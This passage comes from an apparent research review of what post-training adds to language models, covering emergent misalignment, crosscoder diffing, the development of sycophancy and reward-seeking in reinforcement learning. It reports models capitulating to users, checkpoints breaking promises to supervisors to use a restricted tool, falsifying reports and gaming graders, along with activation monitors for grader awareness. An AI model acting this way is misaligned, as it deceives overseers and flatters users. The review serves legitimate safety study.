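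Drake and Eberstadt show that training on a small dataset can still change a model a lot. They used the same 6,000 insecure examples with two training methods. The activations moved towards the persona with LoRA and away from it when all the weights were trained. The total movement was also about 1.75 times as large when all the weights were trained as with the smallest version of LoRA. With LoRA, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

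They suggest that a small update has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens a persona that already tends to produce such code. A larger update can build the mechanism without strengthening the persona. If so, the same data could lead to selection or construction depending on the method. But the pattern is not general. It did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and training on bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter model misaligned about 22% of the time even when all its weights could change. Wang and colleagues also updated all the weights of GPT-4o, and training on insecure code still made it broadly misaligned.

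## What does post-training add that pretraining did not contain?

A crosscoder describes a base model and its chat version with one shared list of features, so it is better suited to finding features that post-training adds than an autoencoder trained on pretraining text. But in early crosscoders, most features that seemed to exist only in the chat model turned out to be in the base model too.

### Why old features looked new

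Minder and colleagues traced the errors to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. For each active feature, the standard crosscoder pays a cost proportional to

$$f_j\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

where $f_j$ is the feature's strength and the two $d_j$ are its directions in the two models. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation but only 0.15 units to the base model's. If the penalty has a weight of 0.4, the crosscoder does best by shortening each direction by 0.2. The chat direction shrinks to 0.8, and the base direction disappears because its length can't go below zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although both models have it.

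The penalty also does not stop the crosscoder from splitting a shared feature in two. If both directions have length 1, one shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same text also add 2 in total. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

Capping the number of active features instead, as their corrected crosscoder does, lets a weak base direction survive and makes splitting a feature wasteful.

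To check the result, they took each feature labeled chat-only and found the multiple of its chat direction that best explained the base model's activations. They then divided this by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. By this measure, most of the features that the standard crosscoder labeled chat-only were also present in the base model, while most of those labeled by the corrected crosscoder were not.

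Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They took the 3,176 features that the corrected crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model and split them in half by rank. For each half, they added the chat model's version of the features to the base model's activations at a middle layer, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and compared its predictions with those of the unaltered chat model. Near the start of an answer, adding the higher-ranked half closed 50% of the gap between the two models, and adding the lower-ranked half closed 6%.

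Adding all the features, including shared ones, closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer and 59% over whole answers. But over whole answers, adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap. Any list of chat-only features therefore leaves out much of what post-training changed.

### What remains specific to the chat model

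The corrected crosscoder, trained on Gemma 2 2B, has several chat-only features for different reasons to refuse. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, and is active when a user expresses dislike of French people but not when one asks how to build a bomb. Others respond when the user states something false, asks a question that reaches the limits of the model's knowledge, or leaves out necessary information. The crosscoder also has features for more ordinary matters, such as jokes, requests for a summary and the length of answer the user wants.

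One feature responds to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings. Its strength was 57 for "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?"

Most of these chat-only features seem to tie concepts the base model already has to the assistant's role. Base models can already distinguish true from false statements about simple facts, and harmful from harmless requests. Post-training seems to connect these distinctions to who is speaking and who has to answer. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else, they closed the gap between the two models at least as well as with the most chat-specific half of the features. The markers rarely occur in ordinary text, so pretraining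 would do little to teach a model to gather information there.

However, a new feature can combine old concepts. A model might represent falsehood and represent the user without representing that the user has said something false. If post-training added that combination, it would count as construction. Minder and colleagues can't tell whether chat training created such a feature or changed when an existing one becomes active. One possible test is to probe the base and chat models on chats in which a user either asserts a false statement or mentions that a friend believes it. If a probe could distinguish the two cases in the chat model but not in the base model, that would be evidence of construction.

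Crosscoders can also miss new features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that a crosscoder lowers its error most by finding features that help reconstruct both models, so it learns features exclusive to one model late or not at all. They reserved part of the feature list for each model. In artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard design, but it usually produced more false positives.

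Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two chat models from different developers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their version of the crosscoder found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen. A standard crosscoder with Minder and colleagues' correction found only one broad feature, for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The number of features attributed to post-training therefore depends partly on how sensitive the tool is to them.

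The amount of change inside a model does not show what post-training added. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three base models on examples of helpful or harmless answers. The arrangement of the models' activations changed most in the earliest part of training, but the models still refused only 2% to 3% of harmful prompts. Training on helpful answers and training on harmless ones also changed the arrangement in similar ways. Much of the early change may therefore come from adapting to dialogue in general.

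### When models begin to give in to users

Character traits may be hard to find in a list of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken computed a persona vector for sycophancy in Llama, and its cosine similarity with the closest of 131,072 features was only 0.38. The development of sycophancy is easier to follow in behaviour. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured sycophantic behaviour at 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 model lineages, each running from the start of pretraining to one released model.

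Each trial begins with a short account of a moral situation, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the action was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. They ran each of the 240 accounts with both verdicts. The user then states an opinion, challenges the answer without stating an opinion ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. Finally, the user asks for a second verdict, and the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each verdict.

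The neutral remark is necessary because models often drop a planted verdict without any pressure. Capitulation is the additional switching when the user states the opposite opinion:

$$S_{\text{op}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the planted verdict, and flip is the probability of switching away from it. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B switched with a probability of 0.46 after the neutral remark. $S_{\text{op}}$ was 0.24, so an opposing opinion raised the probability to about 0.70. Huang and Cai also measured deference, which is how far the second verdict follows the user's stated view, regardless of the planted verdict.

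In most lineages, models already deferred and capitulated before post-training, but these behaviours appeared at different times. In OLMo-3 7B, $S_{\text{op}}$ jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining whose data include instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave in to users at its first available checkpoint and showed no steady trend over the next 52 checkpoints. In Apertus 8B, $S_{\text{op}}$ stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 during pretraining, and SFT then raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

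Post-training made the Instruct version of OLMo-3 7B capitulate less and the Think version, which writes out its reasoning, capitulate more. Across 29 lineages, $S_{\text{op}}$ changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released one. These results suggest that post-training usually adjusts a sycophantic tendency the model already has, although researchers often attribute sycophancy to preference training, which can reward agreement.

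That tendency may not come from ordinary text. OLMo-3's jump coincided with the introduction of instruction data, which resemble the examples used in SFT. But Apertus also had instruction-style text in its pretraining data and capitulated little until SFT, so such text doesn't always have this effect.

The planted verdicts may also make base models look more sycophantic than they are, because a base model may abandon a verdict more readily when someone else wrote it. Huang and Cai cite an anonymous 2026 study in which models gave up their own correct answers when challenged. This behavior was largely absent from the base models the study could measure, but present after post-training. Some of the switches in Huang and Cai's test were also corrections, since they planted both correct and wrong verdicts.

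### Which questions a model gives in on

Two models can capitulate equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore recorded how much pressure affected each model's verdict on each account. They then tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern predicted the released model's pattern. Some accounts are close calls on which a model switches easily even without pressure, so they first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers alone. Their score is the share of the remaining error that disappears when they add its pattern under pressure:

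$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error with the pattern}}{\text{error without it}}$$

They computed both errors on accounts they had not used to fit the prediction. If adding the pattern reduced the error from 100 to 15, $I$ would be 0.85.

This comparison covers six released models that share a base with models trained by another route. For the pattern under an opposing opinion, the base model scored at most 0.15, and the released model's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85 to 0.98. None of the models trained from the same base by another route scored above 0.44. The table gives scores for versions of OLMo-3 7B, combining all 13 kinds of pressure. The RL-Zero models were trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

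| Released model | Base model | Best sibling | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Think | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.94 | 0.91 | – | – |
| RL-Zero, code | 0.91 | 0.90 | – | – |
| RL-Zero, general | 0.81 | 0.84 | – | – |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 0.58 | 0.67 | – | – |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 0.33 | 0.70 | – | – |

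The RL-Zero models show that the base model has its own pattern, which can survive further training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed it, but training on instruction following changed it much more, and SFT and DPO replaced nearly all of it. One explanation is that the pattern changes when training teaches the model how to respond to users, but the runs may also have differed in how much they changed the weights.

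This exception depends on the conversation format. The scores in the table come from conversations with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, which base models can follow. With the released models' chat format, the base model's score for the general RL-Zero model fell from 0.81 to 0.20.

The account about the peanuts shows how differently Hermes-3 and Meta's instruct model can behave, although both come from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. An opposing opinion raised the probability of a switch from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

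These differences matter when checking a model for sycophancy before release. Huang and Cai listed the 48 accounts, out of 240, on which pressure most affected Tülu-3 70B. A list of the same length from the model's own DPO checkpoint contained 90% of those accounts. A list from a sibling model with the same base contained 50%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Testing one model is therefore a poor way to find the weak points of another model from the same base.

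The base model's activations contained some information about the final pattern that was missing from its answers. Adding the activations to the prediction removed a further 7% of the error for the released versions of OLMo-3 7B and 17% to 18% for those of the 32B model. But activations from unrelated model families also helped a little, so part of this information may be about the questions themselves, such as which accounts people find debatable.

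All the accounts are in English, and each has only two possible verdicts. The public checkpoints also differ in data, training method and length of training, so the study shows where the changes occur but cannot isolate their cause.

### An inherited direction with new triggers

These results are compatible with the finding that a sycophancy direction from early in pretraining still steers the assistant. Steering adds the direction on every prompt, so it tests what the direction does, not when the model would activate it unaided. The base model and the assistant could share the direction but activate it in different conversations, so the base model might not predict where the assistant gives in.

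Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from Apertus's pretraining checkpoints and could use them to steer the instruct model, yet Huang and Cai found little capitulation in Apertus until supervised fine-tuning. The model seems to have represented sycophancy well before it made much use of that representation in conversations with users.

Here, selection includes any change in when a model uses an existing representation. Selection can still add a lot. Hermes-3 and Meta's instruct model started from identical weights but came to give in on different questions, so their training data or methods must have caused much of the difference. This is consistent with the persona selection model, because two assistants that are both moderately eager to please can still differ in what they concede.

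Alternatively, the inherited sycophancy direction may have nothing to do with capitulation. A model could change its verdict because it has become uncertain, or because people in its training data often back down when challenged. Researchers could test this by measuring the direction while OLMo-3's Instruct and Think versions answer Huang and Cai's questions. If the direction causes capitulation, it should be most active on different questions in the two models, and removing it should make both keep their verdicts when challenged.

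### Does reinforcement learning build new strategies?

SFT and DPO train a model on given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own answers, so it could find strategies that nobody demonstrated. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studies the question in an artificial grammar, where the researchers knew exactly what pretraining had contained. It concludes that a model can combine simple skills from pretraining into new strategies.

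Both could be right, since a model can amplify simple skills while it learns to combine them. The change to the weights may also be very simple. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest component of each weight update, a matrix of rank 1, and recovered over 99% of the gains in reasoning. A change this simple fits selection or rewiring better than it fits the addition of many new concepts. It can still alter behaviour greatly. In one case, a rank-1 update produced more emergent misalignment than larger updates did.

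### Models that try to please the grader

For safety, the most worrying strategy that reinforcement learning could produce is reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader, the process that scores its answers, and acts on what it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims. The two behave differently when the grader makes mistakes or is absent.

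Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks according to which graders favour one style of code and users favour another. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, and the documents described what graders and users prefer but not how AI models respond. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

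$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

Here "rate" is how often the model's code has style $f$, and the user always prefers the style that the grader does not. This conflict is essential because, in preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others agreed, so a model that followed users' preferences could look like one that followed the grader's.

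Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities but included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law. The late checkpoints had therefore not simply become more responsive to whatever preferences they had read about.

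The test also worked for honesty. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. After reading that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. After reading that graders reward honesty and leadership wants the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a similar change in a task that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports.

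The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any documents. The documents' main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This supports the idea of reward-seeking, but it also means the documents did not make an honest model dishonest.

Two checks suggest that the method measures what it should. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly showed whom each model had been trained to please. Other researchers had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, and its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

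### Is reward-seeking a new concept or a new use?

A base model's training data probably includes a great deal about exams, teachers and people who work only to please an inspector. The model also learns about software tests and, from recent data, about how developers score AI systems. Reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to connect the idea of a grader to the model's own choices than to create that idea.

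Some of the o3 results support this. In tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the run reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt mention a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. If early checkpoints reason about graders roughly as often as late ones but act less on what they believe graders reward, the representation came first and its influence grew later. That growth would be rewiring, or selection if a weaker influence already existed.

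This argument has two weaknesses. The late checkpoint may have learned the invented documents better, although the small changes in the other comparisons make that less likely. The early checkpoint had already gone through some reinforcement learning, so it can't show what the base model represented.

Evidence from the internals of such models comes mainly from Anthropic's reports on its own training, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish environments by how easily a model could exploit them for reward. This distinction grew during training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not write down.

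When Anthropic's researchers also steered Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This goes further than the probe results because it suggests the model was using the representation to earn reward without anyone prompting it to. Steering could also lower reward by damaging the model generally, so the result would be most convincing if steering equally strongly in random directions had no such effect.

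A representation that grows during post-training could have been weak in the base model or absent from it. Testing the late model's probe on the base model, in environments the probe was not trained on, would help to distinguish these cases. Success would suggest that post-training selected or rewired something the base model already represented. Failure would be weaker evidence that post-training constructed the representation, because the base model might have represented the same concept along a different direction.

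### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread during reinforcement learning even if nobody rewards it, provided that answers with the trait score better. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait $s$ is

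$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's share, before rescaling so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose a model considers the grader in 10% of its answers. These succeed 80% of the time, the others succeed 60% of the time, and each round of training multiplies an answer's share by its success rate. The share that considers the grader rises to 12.9% after one round and to about two thirds after ten, although the score never mentions such reasoning.

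*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on a small artificial system in which every quantity could be computed exactly. Traits became more common when they went together with good answers and rarer when they went together with bad ones, and the equation closely matched both changes.

Under the simple equation, selection can't spread a trait that no answer has, because the covariance is zero. The first examples have to come from something else, such as pretraining or a chance combination of existing skills.

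Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They aim to find the pressures that make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can address the cause.

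Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Reasoning about what the grader will reward can help on almost any task, while a trick for skipping one kind of software test helps only where that test occurs. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it starts out very rare. The variety needed grows with the initial rarity, roughly as a power law. For example, if a tenfold rarer starting point required twice the variety, a hundredfold rarer one would require four times as much. Both analyses track how common a strategy becomes, so they don't show whether the strategy uses a representation from pretraining or a new one.

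The effect does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026, a LessWrong post) repeated Højmark and colleagues' test on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and found no increase in how often the model sided with the grader. Huang and Cai similarly found that reinforcement learning after DPO left Olmo 3's pattern of yielding largely unchanged. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect seen in o3, or SFT and DPO may have made the model less susceptible to it. If the cause was too little variety, a more varied run of the same length should make Olmo 3 side with the grader more often.
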